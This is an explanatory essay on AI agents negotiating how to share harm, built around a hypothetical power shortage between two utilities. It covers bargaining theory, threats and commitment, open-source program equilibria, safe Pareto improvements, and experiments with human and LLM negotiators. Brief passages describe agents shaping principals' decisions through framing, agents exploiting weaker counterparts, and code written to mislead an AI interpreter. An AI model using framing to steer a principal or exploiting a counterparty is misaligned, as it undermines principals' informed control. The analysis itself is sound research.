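Suppose North's utility orders its agent to treat any cut above 20 MW as worse than no deal, while South's agent will accept anything better than the real fallback. If the agents follow the Nash rule, they treat 20 MW as North's fallback and settle halfway between 10 and 20, so North's cut is 15 MW, half the cut an ordinary agent would have obtained. If South gives its own agent the same order, the two agents will accept at most 40 MW between them, which is too little for a deal. The choice of agents therefore leads to the same four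 outcomes as the table. A tough agent gets its principal a smaller cut when the other agent is ordinary, but two tough agents produce the worst result for both principals.

The order helps North only if South's agent can see it and believes it is final. A limit kept secret only rules out good deals. This complicates an agent's duty of confidentiality, because revealing a limit helps the principal if the limit is tough but hurts if it is soft. If principals disclose only tough limits, the other side may take silence as a sign of a soft one.

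Requiring the agent to ask its principal before accepting a larger cut gives it less bargaining power but is safer, because the principal can still keep the talks from failing. This protection disappears if the negotiation takes seconds and nobody at the utility can answer in time.

### Changing the fallback

Suppose North persuades the operator to cut it by only 40 MW if the talks fail, instead of 50. The Nash rule then picks the midpoint between 10 and 40, so North's cut falls from 30 to 25 MW. North saves $10,000 and South loses another $25,000, although the talks succeed and nobody uses the new fallback. More generally, if the fallback cuts are *n* for North and *s* for South, the Nash rule cuts North by

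(*n* + 60 − *s*) / 2.

A region saves half a megawatt for every megawatt it removes from its own fallback or adds to the other's. South's fallback is already a total blackout, but North could still make it worse. If North threatened to withhold repair crews after failed talks, which would cost South an extra $50,000, the Nash rule would again cut North by 25 MW. If the regions used side payments instead, the same threat would raise South's payment by $25,000.

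The rule rewards self-protection and threats equally, but self-protection lowers the cost of failed talks while threats raise it. If South answers North's move by securing its own 40 MW fallback, the deal returns to 30/30 and failure costs $280,000 instead of $350,000. If South answers North's threat by threatening North with $20,000 of extra harm, the deal also returns to 30/30, but failure costs $420,000.

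A threat needs a commitment behind it when carrying it out would hurt the side that made it. If North has threatened to keep its repair crews at home, it gains nothing by doing so once the talks have failed. Schelling's solutions include staking a reputation on the threat and handing the decision to someone whose pay depends on carrying it out. An AI agent could make commitment easier, because its principal could program the retaliation in advance and give up the ability to stop it.

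The best defence also has to be in place before the threat is made. Schelling suggested limiting what negotiators may discuss, so that a delegation sent to settle tariffs on cheese and cars has no authority to respond to a threat about some other tariff. South's utility could likewise authorise its agent to discuss only the size of the cut. North's agent would then gain nothing by mentioning repair crews. But if North has already committed itself to the threat, South's silence can't prevent the harm.

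Weakness is sometimes an advantage. Schelling borrowed the term "coercive deficiency" for an agency's tactic of deliberately spending its annual budget early so that the government has to give it more. South could try the same tactic by letting its hospitals' backup generators decay. Against a rival that doesn't care about South's patients, this only worsens South's fallback, and therefore the deal it can get. It could work on an operator that has to keep hospitals running, so operators have reason to ask why a region is so vulnerable before protecting it.

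It isn't clear whether a lopsided fallback makes negotiations more likely to fail. Powell (1996), in *Bargaining in the Shadow of Power*, identified two opposing effects. A weak party has more to fear from a breakdown, which makes it more willing to accept a given demand, but it also faces larger demands, which it is more likely to reject.

### Deals that one side would later break

In the deal with payments, North takes the whole 60 MW cut and South pays it $135,000. Once the cut is over, South has nothing more to gain by paying. If North expects South not to pay, it will refuse the deal, leaving the regions with a split such as 30/30, which costs $90,000 more in total.

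Fearon compares rival states to two gunslingers who would both rather live in peace than have a gunfight, but would each like best of all to shoot the other in the back. Without a sheriff, neither can believe the other's promise. In his model, two states dispute a prize worth 1. State A wins with probability *p*₁ if it attacks first and *p*₂ if it is the second to strike, and war costs the two states *c*ₐ and *c*ᵦ. A deal that gives A a share *x* of the prize lasts only if

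*p*₁ − *c*ₐ < *x* < *p*₂ + *c*ᵦ.

If *p*₁ is 80%, *p*₂ is 30% and war costs each side 20% of the prize, *x* would have to be both above 60% and below 50%. So no lasting deal exists, although both states would prefer many deals to war.

The same thing can happen on the grid. Suppose that after agreeing to 30/30, either utility could cheat by drawing power early and take a cut of only 15 MW. No split would give both regions 15 MW or less, so at least one would always be tempted to cheat. Cheating on the 30/30 deal would save North $30,000 and South $75,000, so penalties above those amounts would remove the temptation if they were certain to be imposed.

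The prospect of future deals can sometimes replace a penalty. South saves $135,000 if it doesn't pay North. If the regions then used the 30/30 split in every later shortage, South would lose $150,000 each time instead of $135,000, so it would take more than nine shortages to outweigh the original gain. If North instead refused all future deals, South would lose another $115,000 each time, and two shortages would be enough. But carrying out that threat would cost North $40,000 more per shortage than the 30/30 split, and both sides would soon want to renegotiate. Having the operator hold a deposit before the cut begins avoids these problems.

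Enforcement also matters for harm that can't be split. Powell (2006) argued that disputes over indivisible things are really commitment problems. A coin toss can settle them, but only if the loser accepts the result.

### Agents that can read each other's code

Programs can make a kind of commitment that people rarely can, because they can inspect each other before either acts. In the standard example, the Prisoner's Dilemma, two players each get 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets 0. Each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, so both defect.

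In 2004 Moshe Tennenholtz asked what happens if each player submits a program that can read the other's code. A pair of programs is a program equilibrium if neither player could gain by changing only their own program. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) describes his simplest example, CliqueBot, which cooperates if the other program is an exact copy of itself and defects otherwise. Two CliqueBots cooperate, and a player who switches to any other program gets a payoff of at most 1.

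The two utilities could both submit this program: "If the other program is identical, accept an equal cut. Otherwise accept no more than 15 MW." Each would then take a 30 MW cut. A utility that submitted a different program would face a cut of at least 45 MW, so neither has a reason to switch.

Cooperating only with exact copies is fragile, since one extra comma in either program would prevent cooperation. A later design, DupocBot, cooperates only if it can prove that the other program will cooperate with it. Critch and colleagues showed in 2022 that two copies of DupocBot will find this proof and cooperate if they can search through long enough proofs, even though the requirement seems circular because each must first prove what the other will do.

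Analysing an opponent's code has been harder in practice than in theory. *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (2026) recounts a 2013 tournament for programs playing the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which such analysis was so unreliable that the top finishers ignored their opponents' code. Language models may do better. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) uses them as approximate interpreters that judge what the other side's code means without proving it. *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025) has them both write and analyse the programs. But an approximate interpretation is a weaker guarantee than a proof, because an opponent can write code that misleads the model.

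The main problem with using program equilibria to divide harm is that there are too many of them. Identical programs could also specify 45/15 or 12/48 and reject any other program. Any split that takes between 10 and 50 MW from North can be an equilibrium in this way. The code can enforce any of these splits, but it doesn't help the utilities choose one, and they can still clash if they submit different programs.

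### Why capable agents might still clash

Economists usually assume that bargainers reach an equilibrium, in which each makes the best reply to the other's strategy. Anthony DiGiovanni, a researcher at the Center on Long-Term Risk, thinks this assumption leads them to overlook the most important danger.

*A high-level model of AI bargaining* (DiGiovanni, 2026) divides bargaining into two phases. In the first, each agent can commit itself to part or all of a program, open or close the channels through which it learns about the other's commitments, or spend time preparing. The second phase begins once each agent knows the other's final program. The agents then exchange demands and say what they will do if the talks fail. The model leaves out private information and partly credible commitments, so neither can cause a clash in it.

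The cause is that an agent can be better off not knowing what the other has done. An example in DiGiovanni's *Taboo “equilibrium”* (2026) can be adapted to the power cut. Suppose North registers its program on a trusted server, and South's agent can avoid a clash by reading it before choosing its own. North may have added a clause that makes its agent accept a 30 MW cut if South hasn't looked, but only 15 MW if it has. If the clause is there, South loses $225,000 when its agent looks. If South's agent insists on a 15 MW cut without looking, South loses $75,000 if North gives in and $250,000 if they clash. Insisting without looking therefore has the lower expected loss unless the chance of a clash is above 86%.

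A promise to back down whenever the demands clash has the same weakness, because it rewards the other side for demanding more. Two agents also cannot rely on thinking alike, because even if they accept the same theory of rational choice, they may have different evidence or model the situation differently.

One objection is that capable agents would learn to predict each other from past behaviour. DiGiovanni replies that past cases may have involved much lower stakes, and that the other agent may have changed its expectations since. This reply is more convincing for a rare emergency than for ordinary shortages, in which the same utilities meet every winter and can learn each other's habits. DiGiovanni also shows only that capable agents can clash, not how often they would.

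### Making a clash less harmful

If the agents might clash anyway, the utilities could agree in advance to limit the damage. Suppose the operator accepts a plan under which failed talks lead to cuts of 35/35 instead of 50/50. North would then lose $70,000 in a clash and South $175,000, a total of $245,000 instead of $350,000.

In 2022, Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer introduced safe Pareto improvements, which are changes to how parties bargain that leave none of them worse off, and can leave at least one better off, whatever their original strategies were. *Choosing What Game to Play without Selecting Equilibria* (2025) explains that we can sometimes tell that one game will turn out better than another without predicting how people will play either. The parties therefore needn't agree on what is fair or on who would have won otherwise.

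But the 35/35 plan is safe only if the agents' demands stay the same, and it gives them a reason to demand more. Suppose each agent can accept 30 MW or insist on 26, and an agent that doesn't insist will take 34 MW if the other does. If both insist, the fallback applies. With a fallback of 50 MW each, insisting is the better choice only if the chance that the other side also insists is below 20%. With 35 MW each, that threshold rises to 80%.

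A clash costs $140,000 more than a 30/30 deal under the old fallback and $35,000 more under the new one. The plan therefore backfires if clashes become more than four times as common. If they rose from 10% of talks to 50%, for example, their average cost per talk would rise from $14,000 to $17,500.

DiGiovanni's research agenda proposes two tests for this problem. Under participation independence, South's demand must be the same as if North hadn't joined the plan. Under foreknowledge independence, it must be the same as if South had known in advance that North wouldn't join. If South raises its demand because it expects North to join, and keeps the higher demand whether or not North does, it passes the first test but fails the second.

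DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé (2024), in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*, build the first kind of independence into what they call renegotiation programs. Such a program works in steps:

1. If the other program doesn't renegotiate, bargain as usual.
2. If it does, work out what the two usual strategies would do against each other.
3. If they would clash, compare the milder outcomes that each side has said it would accept.
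4. If both accept the same one, carry it out. Otherwise, let the clash happen.

This is demanding for the utilities. If North is bound to 15 MW, South must still accept 45 MW, as it would have under the old fallback, even though it would now take only 35 MW in a clash.

DiGiovanni and colleagues avoid this difficulty by offering less. In their main example, two AI assistants must agree on a time for a meeting. Each principal gets 3 from its favourite slot and 1 from the other's favourite, a third slot gives both of them 1, and no meeting gives them 0. If each assistant insists on its own principal's favourite, they can safely renegotiate to the third slot, where each principal gets exactly what it would have got if its assistant had given in.

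They proved that, under certain assumptions, each party will be willing to accept a safety net of this kind. The result guarantees everyone at least as much as they would get from the efficient outcome they like least. The 35/35 plan is more generous than that, so the result doesn't cover it. The guarantee doesn't help North or South, because South's worst efficient outcome is to lose all 50 MW, North's is to lose 60, and the existing fallback is no worse for either region. It would help only if failed talks left a region worse off than its worst efficient outcome. For example, if failed talks blacked out both regions completely, the guarantee would limit North's cut to 60 MW instead of 100 and save North $80,000.

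Threats inspired an earlier version of the idea, which the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements* traces to unpublished work by Oesterheld in 2016. South could instruct its agent to give in to a threat against a worthless test meter as readily as to a threat against its hospitals. If the meter were slightly easier to destroy, North would threaten it instead, and carrying out the threat would hurt nobody. The weakness is that North has to believe South would make real concessions to save a worthless meter.

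### Shrinking all the stakes together

The 35/35 plan encourages higher demands because it improves only one row of the table. *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) describes a way to improve every row without changing the incentives. The parties play a "token game", whose moves mean nothing in themselves, after committing to carry out a particular result for each combination of moves.

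For the power cut, each agent's token move could be to insist on 15 MW or not to. The utilities agree that each utility's final loss will be half of what it would have been in ordinary talks, plus $10,000 for North and $30,000 for South.

| Who insists | Ordinary talks, North / South | Token game, North / South |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | $60,000 / $150,000 | $40,000 / $105,000 |
| Only North | $30,000 / $225,000 | $25,000 / $142,500 |
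| Only South | $90,000 / $75,000 | $55,000 / $67,500 |
| Both | $100,000 / $250,000 | $60,000 / $155,000 |

The formula reduces both regions' losses in every row. It also halves the difference between any two of a region's possible losses, so insisting is worthwhile at the same odds as before, and neither agent has a new reason to be tougher.

These results can be produced with North always taking the whole 60 MW cut, which is the cheapest plan. If both agents insist, South pays $155,000, with $60,000 going to North and $95,000 to an outside fund. The payment to the fund keeps a clash costly, which is necessary for the agents to behave as before. The regions lose that $95,000, but the physical harm never rises above the unavoidable minimum.

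Sauerberg and Oesterheld also suggest selling the fund's share to an outsider in advance, much like an insurance contract, so that the parties recover some of its value. They found that with such an outsider, a safe improvement exists in almost every game where the parties' interests aren't completely opposed. The buyer would need to watch for fraud, because the utilities could sell the claim and then secretly agree never to clash.

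If both utilities would sign a simple 30/30 contract, they should, because it is easier than the token game. The game is for cases where one or both would refuse. If North and South each expect the other to give in, both believe they would lose by signing. The token game benefits both of them whichever is right, as long as their agents treat it exactly as they would the real negotiation. That assumption is plausible for software that responds only to payoffs, but less certain for a language model, which might respond to how the game is described.

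### What the agents would have to prove

The guarantee for renegotiation programs has demanding conditions. *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining* lists several: the parties know each other's payoffs and possible strategies, commit independently, and can be certain that each commitment is real. Each party must also believe the other won't punish it for being willing to renegotiate. DiGiovanni has since acknowledged that the 2024 algorithm needs repair, because it provides its safety net even to an opponent that renegotiates more aggressively in response.

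Few real agents are that transparent. Duclaux and colleagues point out that an agent may know only which company or family of models its opponent comes from, or may be able to question the opponent without seeing inside it. In their experiments with the Prisoner's Dilemma, programs with more information about each other cooperated more, so even partial transparency may help agents cooperate. It may also help two agents cooperate against outsiders, such as the third town that depends on North's pumping station.

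Transparency has drawbacks for the principals as well. Code that proves how South's agent would respond to every offer may also reveal that South would pay up to $250,000 and that its agent would give in to a firm demand. Being able to make binding promises also strengthens the position of the agent trying to commit itself to 15 MW.

*Promises Made, Promises Kept* (2025) is about a less ambitious approach, which is to rely on promises that others can check afterwards. In the token game, the operator could collect both moves in sealed form, hold a $155,000 deposit from South, and release the money according to the agreed table once North has taken its cut. Neither utility would have to show the other its agent's code, but both would have to agree on the table before the shortage and trust the operator to follow it.

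## Experiments and surveys with people

A deal also has to satisfy the people behind the agents. If South's utility finds a deal insulting, it can refuse to sign or tell its agent to hold out next time, even if the deal is better than the fallback. Experiments with people are good evidence of what principals may accept, but poor evidence of how AI agents will bargain. They also can't show that a split is fair, because a split that most people accept can still be unfair.

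### The ultimatum game, with a gain and with a loss

Most of the evidence comes from the ultimatum game, which Werner Güth and colleagues introduced in 1982. One player, the proposer, suggests how to divide a sum such as $10, and the other, the responder, accepts or rejects the offer. If the responder rejects it, both get nothing. A responder who cared only about money would take anything above zero, but people often turn down low offers.

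In the loss version, each player starts with $10 and the two must absorb a $10 loss between them. If the responder rejects the proposed split, each loses the full $10. The unavoidable harm is $10, and a rejection adds $10 of avoidable harm.

The two versions lead to the same final sums. A proposer who assigns the responder $7 of the loss leaves them with $3, as does one who offers $3 from a $10 gain. If people play the two versions differently, the framing must be the cause.

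Framing could push responders in either direction, as Cochard and Flage (2023) explain in *Sharing Losses in Dictator and Ultimatum Games*. People tend to feel a loss more strongly than an equal gain, which should make responders keener to avoid the large loss that follows a rejection. But people may also resent an unequal split more when they are sharing a loss. In Cochard and Flage's model, the least a responder will agree to be left with is

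*αw* / (*θ*/*ρ* + 2*α*),

where *w* is the sum at stake, *α* is how much the responder minds ending up behind, *θ* is the extra weight of losing money and *ρ* is the extra weight of inequality when the players share a loss. With gains, *θ* and *ρ* are both 1.

With gains, a responder with an *α* of 1 and $10 at stake insists on at least $3.33. With losses, if losing money counts double and inequality counts the same as before, the minimum drops to $2.50, so the responder would bear up to $7.50 of the loss. If inequality counts double instead, the minimum rises to $4, and the responder would bear no more than $6.

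### Responders become harder to satisfy

The evidence mostly favours resentment. In *Gain and Loss Ultimatums* (2005), Buchan, Croson and colleagues had the same people play the ultimatum game over both gains and losses, first in the United States and then in the United States, China and Japan. When sharing losses, proposers offered more and responders demanded more. Buchan and colleagues report that this held in all three countries, although Cochard and Flage class the Chinese result as not significant.

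Zhou and Wu (2011), in *Sharing losses and sharing gains*, ran three experiments that help explain the pattern. Participants rated the same unfair offer as more unfair when it divided a loss rather than a gain. They also tended to associate the word "loss" with "unfair", and those with stronger associations rejected more offers.

Cochard and Flage combined almost 7,000 observations from 28 papers. They included the dictator game, in which the other player cannot reject the split. The last column below shows the difference between the loss and gain versions within the same studies, in standard deviations, a measure of how much people's choices vary.

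| Decision | Average when sharing a loss | Change from the gain version |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the loss a dictator passes on | 61% | 0.18 more generous |
| Share of the loss a proposer passes on | 52% | 0.13 more generous |
| Largest share a responder accepts | 64% | 0.39 more demanding |

The result for responders is the most reliable of the three. It comes from 16 comparisons that agree closely. The result for proposers narrowly misses statistical significance unless the analysis adjusts for differences in how researchers ran the experiments.

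If responders become much more demanding and proposers only slightly more generous, more talks should fail. Responders rejected 31% of offers in the loss games, compared with 16% in an earlier review of games about gains. This comparison is probably less precise than it looks, because the two figures come from different studies with different participants, but newer evidence also suggests that people reject more offers when dividing losses.

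In *Norm focusing and losses*, Kierspel, Neumann and colleagues (2024) analysed ultimatum games among 550 people in Germany, with €10 at stake. Responders rejected 15 offers (11%) in the loss version and three (2%) in the gain version, with about 138 pairs in each. Proposers may have caused part of the increase, because some tried to pass on 90% or more of the loss.

### Why proposers' behaviour varies between studies

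Cochard and Flage's overview lists 21 comparisons in which people shared losses more equally than gains or demanded more, 14 with no significant difference, and three with the opposite effect. Those three are a 2010 study by Lusk and Hudson, in which proposers made more aggressive offers over losses, and two games run by Windrich and colleagues in 2022.

The amount at stake can't explain why people treat gains and losses differently within a study. The way researchers create the loss better explains why studies disagree. Most researchers give participants money and then take part of it back in the same session, so the loss may not feel real. Kierspel and colleagues instead paid people €15 two weeks before the loss game and had them bring back whatever they lost. Because the money was already theirs, losing it was closer to a real loss.

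But participants in the gain version came to the laboratory only once. Cochard and Flage found that people were usually about 0.24 standard deviations more generous with losses than with gains, but 0.22 less generous when researchers paid in advance only in the loss version. When people in both versions received advance payment and made two visits, they were again more generous with losses. An extra trip to avoid losing money may annoy people, and two weeks also gives them time to plan how to keep it. Few studies have used advance payment, so this explanation is plausible but not settled.

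Other experiments use losses that nobody can repay, such as electric shocks or time spent waiting in a laboratory. Cochard and Flage found no significant difference between how people shared these losses and how they shared money, which is some evidence that near-equal sharing isn't just a habit people have with an experimenter's money. However, the margin of error is wide enough that there could be a difference of several percentage points, and a few shocks are much less serious than a hospital losing power.

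When sharing losses, non-students left the other player about 12 percentage points more than students did. Laboratory results from students may therefore overstate how selfish a utility's managers are, although managers spending their customers' money might behave differently from people spending their own.

### Equal shares of what?

In these games, both players start with the same amount and lose a dollar for every dollar they give up, so an equal split is easy to recognise. North and South have no obvious equal split, because equal cuts cost South far more money than North, while equal money losses require a much larger cut from North. The experiments suggest that either principal may reject a deal it considers unequal, but they don't show which kind of equality it will use to judge the deal, so they can't settle the choice between the equal-loss and equal-gain rules.

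The players also had nobody to blame for the loss. Kierspel and colleagues point out that people may share more generously when a loss looks like bad luck. South's utility would probably demand more if it thought North had caused the shortage by neglecting its power stations.

Information about other people's behaviour can also shift expectations. Kierspel and colleagues told some participants what earlier proposers had done on average, and the new proposals clustered more tightly around that average. Proposers in this group kept 51% of a gain but passed on 55% of a loss, a significant difference. Much of this difference may reflect the averages they were told, which were 53% for gains and the equivalent of 57% for losses.

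Another group read that a rational proposer would take as much as possible and a rational responder would accept. Their proposals varied much more, especially when they were dividing losses, but their average demand did not rise significantly. Agents that explain this textbook solution when advising their principals may persuade some of them to make demands that a human on the other side will reject.

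### When the loss grows during the talks

*Cognition and framing in sequential bargaining for gains and losses* (Camerer and Johnson, 1993) describes experiments in which delay made the outcome worse, as when a power shortage deepens while the parties argue. Two players took turns making offers for up to three rounds. In the gain version, they began with $5.00, which shrank to $2.50 in the second round and $1.25 in the third. In the loss version, the loss grew by equivalent amounts with each delay.

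Players who care only about money can find the solution by working backwards. In the last round, the first player could demand the whole $1.25. In the second round, the other player would have to offer $1.25 and could keep the other $1.25. So in the first round, the first player can offer $1.25 and keep $3.75.

People didn't bargain like this. *Detecting Failures of Backward Induction* (Johnson, Camerer and colleagues, 2002), a later study of three-round bargaining, found an average offer of $2.11. The researchers recorded which figures players looked at on a screen and found that most did not look far ahead. Concern for the other player's feelings explains only part of the generosity, because players offered a computer almost as much.

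Framing the problem as a loss made agreement harder. *Gains versus Costs in Legislative Bargaining* reports that when players in the 1993 experiments divided losses, offers varied more, more were rejected in the first round, and proposers had lower payoffs. Kierspel and colleagues add that the average offer was about the same. Responders again seem to have changed their behavior more than proposers.

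An AI agent that can work backwards would open with $1.25 if it assumed the other side could too. Against a person, that offer would often fail, and the delay would cost both sides. Johnson and colleagues trained some people to work backwards and paired them with untrained players. Offers ended up about halfway between the theoretical $1.25 and $2.11, so the trained players evidently could not impose that solution.

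### Describing the same deal as a gain or a loss

In freer negotiations, a loss frame also seems to cause more deadlocks. Margaret Neale and Max Bazerman reported in 1985 that negotiators were more likely to agree when outcomes were described to them as gains. One explanation is that people will give up part of a possible profit more readily than something they already have. The cause is less certain than the effect, because Neale and Bazerman assumed that the framing changed people's attitude to risk but did not measure that attitude separately.

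In the ultimatum game, loss aversion should make responders more willing to settle, because rejecting the offer guarantees the largest loss. In an open negotiation, a party that refuses an offer can still hope for a better one, so loss aversion may make it more stubborn instead.

South's agent could describe the 30/30 deal to its principal as saving $100,000 compared with failed talks or as costing $150,000 compared with normal supply. Both descriptions are accurate, but South's managers may be more likely to approve the first. The agent's choice of wording therefore gives it some influence over a decision that its mandate leaves to the principal.

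People also give some costs more weight than others. Participants in *Valuation of gains and losses, fairness and negotiation outcomes* arbitrated disputes over dividing gains or sharing responsibility for losses. They gave far more weight to direct costs than to opportunity costs, the benefits a party missed out on. If North took the whole cut, people would presumably be more willing to compensate its factories for spoiled stock than for orders the factories had to turn down. The bargaining solutions count a dollar of either loss equally, so a settlement that follows them may strike people as overpaying North for the lost orders.

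### What people find appropriate when an AI decides

A principal may also judge a deal differently because a machine negotiated it. Niszczota and Antoniou (2026) tested this in *Do people expect different behavior from large language models acting on their behalf?* with representative samples of 1,153 people in the UK and 1,505 in the US. Participants rated possible decisions on a four-point scale from "very socially inappropriate" to "very socially appropriate".

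The researchers measured social norms using Erin Krupka and Roberto Weber's method. Participants earned a bonus if their answer to a randomly chosen question matched the most common answer in their group. The bonus rewarded them for predicting what others consider appropriate, so the ratings measure a perceived norm and may differ from participants' private opinions.

In the UK experiment, participants rated all 11 ways of splitting £10 in whole pounds in a dictator game. Some learned that a person had chosen the split, and others that the person had left the choice to a large language model. In the US experiment, participants rated how appropriate it was to reject each possible offer in an ultimatum game. Both players were human in one group, a language model replaced the proposer in another, and one replaced the responder in a third.

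The table shows how the average rating changed when a model, rather than a person, made the split or the offer. The scale runs from −1 to 1, and neighbouring answers are 0.67 apart.

| Share for the other player | Making this split (UK) | Rejecting this offer (US) |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | −0.10 | −0.09 (not significant) |
| 40% | −0.21 | +0.08 (not significant) |
| 50% | −0.20 | +0.06 (not significant) |
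| 60% | −0.12 | +0.12 |
| 80% | −0.06 (not significant) | +0.15 |
| 100% | +0.07 (not significant) | +0.17 |

Participants rated an equal split the most appropriate whether a person or a model chose it. But they judged the model more harshly than the person for every split that gave the other player 70% or less. This included the equal split, so they may have partly disapproved of delegating the decision at all. The differences were small, at most about a third of a step on the scale.

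When the other side could refuse, participants didn't find it more appropriate to reject a low offer from a model than one from a person. They did find it more appropriate to reject an offer of more than half when it came from a model. Niszczota and Antoniou attribute this to people not wanting a model to be unfair to the person it represents. Another possibility is that an unusually generous offer from a machine looks like a mistake.

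Participants had no significant objection to a model rejecting a person's offer on its principal's behalf, but rejection in the game only cost two players a windfall. The experiments didn't cover losses or harm to outsiders, so they don't show whether participants would accept an agent causing a blackout by rejecting a deal.

People's ratings of what is appropriate can also differ from what they do. Niszczota and Antoniou cite a 2025 experiment by Borthakur and colleagues in which people rejected low offers more often when they came from an AI than from a person, and generous offers less often. That experiment measured actual decisions in repeated games, so it is probably a better guide than the ratings to whether the other side will accept a deal. The ratings are more relevant to whether people will think an agent behaved properly.

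The cheapest plan for the power cut could fail that second test. If North's customers hear only that their utility's agent agreed to take all 60 MW, it will look as if the agent conceded everything. They would have to know about South's $135,000 payment to see that North came out ahead.

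## Experiments in which AI agents bargain one to one

A region can also get a worse deal because the other side has a better agent. If South's utility pays for a leading model and North's uses a cheap one, the difference between the models may determine which region loses power. Researchers have studied unequal agents in real markets and simulated negotiations, but nearly all of these involve dividing gains rather than harm.

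### Trading through a weaker agent

In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), 69 employees let the company's AI model, Claude, buy and sell real belongings on their behalf for a week, using real money. Claude first interviewed each of them briefly about what they wanted to sell, what they might buy and how their agent should negotiate, and each got $100 to spend. The agents then posted offers, haggled and closed deals without consulting anyone.

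Anthropic ran four copies of the market in parallel. In two, everyone's agent was Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's frontier model. In the other two, each person had a 50% chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest model, instead. Only one of the all-Opus markets was binding. Agents made 186 deals there, worth just over $4,000, and the employees then met to exchange the goods.

In the mixed markets, people with Opus completed about two more deals each than people with Haiku. Anthropic also compared prices for 161 items that sold in at least two of the four markets. For the same item, Opus got $2.68 more than Haiku as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer. The median price was $12. In one case, Opus sold a broken bicycle for $65, while Haiku sold it to the same buyer for $38.

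The people with the weaker agent mostly didn't notice. On a seven-point scale where 4 meant fair, participants rated Opus's deals 4.05 on average and Haiku's 4.06. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 their Haiku results. A split at least that uneven would happen by chance about a third of the time.

One possible reason is that they ranked whole bundles of purchases and sales, so getting something they liked could matter more than saving a few dollars. But Anthropic also showed them the results of all four markets, and most principals won't have that comparison. South's managers would see only the cut their own agent accepted, not the smaller one a better agent might have won. A utility with $250,000 at stake would examine the deal more carefully than someone selling a bicycle, but it would still need something to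 compare the deal with.

### More value in total, less for the weaker side

A stronger agent can find a deal that is better for both sides, take a larger share for its principal, or both. In *Scaling Laws for Strategic Interactions*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues tried to separate these effects using more than 5,000 games with over 30 models. The agents divided items, bargained over a treaty or chose which shared projects to fund. The researchers measured capability mainly by LMArena rating, which reflects how often people prefer a model's answers to another model's.

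More capable agents achieved more joint value and also took more from weaker agents. Among current frontier models, play shifted from fair to exploitative as capability increased. Giving an agent more reasoning time did not reliably improve its bargaining.

In the power cut example, the total loss can fall while one side ends up worse off. Suppose two weak agents would split the cut 30/30 without a payment. South then switches to a stronger agent, which sees that the cheapest plan is for North to take the whole cut and persuades North's agent to accept it for only $40,000. The total loss falls from $210,000 to $120,000, and South's loss falls from $150,000 to $40,000, but North's loss rises from $60,000 to $80,000. North's agent still had reason to accept, because the fallback would have cost North $100,000.

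Whether a share counts as exploitative depends on the benchmark. An earlier thesis version of the study, also called *Scaling Laws for Strategic Interactions* (2026), compared results with the Nash solution in the first two games. In the third, it used Lindahl cost sharing, under which each party contributes according to how much it values the projects. The Nash benchmark would be a poor choice for a power cut without payments. If South's agent won a 40/20 split, it would appear to have exploited North, even though that split does $30,000 less harm than the Nash rule's 30/30.

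It isn't clear which kinds of negotiation protect the weaker side. The thesis found the strongest signs of exploitation in dividing items and in treaty talks, but Zhang and colleagues report that treaty bargaining was more stable under capability gaps than the other two games. The funding game is the closest to sharing a cost, and when money was scarce, the agents in it mainly struggled to coordinate.

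### What makes an agent better

A general ranking of models is only a rough guide to their bargaining skill. *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) describes a 30-billion-parameter model trained with rewards for good economic results. It captured more than twice the surplus of much larger models, including GPT-5.4. A rich utility could therefore gain an advantage by training a specialist model, and North might not learn of that advantage from any public leaderboard.

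In *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (Liang and Xu, 2026), AI agents bargained in simulated supply chains, and the company behind each model was a better predictor of who would gain than the models' capability ranking. In Stanford HAI's *The Art of the Automated Negotiation*, weaker seller agents made up to 14% less profit than in talks between equals.

Extra software can help a weaker model catch up, at least in finding joint value. In *PieArena*, Zhu, Cui and colleagues (2026) used cases from a business-school course, including a job offer with several terms to trade off. They gave some models a harness, software that tracks both sides' interests and plans each round. On a scale where 1 is the largest joint gain possible, 23 pairs of students averaged 0.87. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 scored 0.80 without the harness and 0.90 with it. GPT-5 improved only from 0.96 to 0.97. But these models were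 negotiating with copies of themselves, so the scores don't show whether a harness would protect a weak agent from a strong one.

Agents in *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (2026) often worked out their partner's preferences early and accurately but didn't reliably use that knowledge to trade one concession for another. Agents for North and South could both realise that North minds the evening outage more and South the daytime one, and still argue throughout the talks over how to split each outage.

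Yale University also analyzed 15,000 simulated negotiations among five leading models. Newsroom America's *Yale Analysis of 15,000 Simulated Negotiations Asks* (2026) reports that the university did not name the models or the winner in its announcement.

### Tough, patient or friendly

Telling an agent to bargain hard made little difference in Project Deal. Items from sellers who had asked for aggressive tactics sold for about $6 more, but nearly all of that came from their higher asking prices. Buyers who had asked for aggressive tactics didn't pay significantly less. In a more controlled sequel, Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026), employees' agents traded books. Anthropic re-ran each market dozens of times with different models and instructions, and again found that the model affected the results more than the instructions did.

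The agents in the book market lost more because they knew too little about their principals than because they traded poorly. After a five-minute chat, an agent was right 61% of the time about which of two books its principal preferred, compared with 50% for guessing. A utility's agent could make a more harmful mistake if nobody had told it which substation supplies a hospital.

Liang and Xu found that instructions can strongly affect how agents divide a surplus. The strongest influence was how patient the prompt told the agents to be, which accounted for 90% of the variation that the study could explain. A principal could choose this setting freely, regardless of how much delay would actually harm it. This finding may be compatible with Project Deal's, because agents there could take their business elsewhere, so stubbornness gave them little leverage over each other. North and South have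 only each other to deal with, which makes patience more valuable.

Delay also reduces what agents gain from bargaining. Liang and Xu's agents reached agreement in 98.9% of talks and captured 95.4% of the available surplus before counting delay. But they took almost three rounds on average, compared with 1.25 in the theoretical benchmark, and the delay wiped out between 21% and 34% of the surplus. If a shortage worsens while the agents talk, each extra round causes avoidable harm, though both utilities may still want a patient agent.

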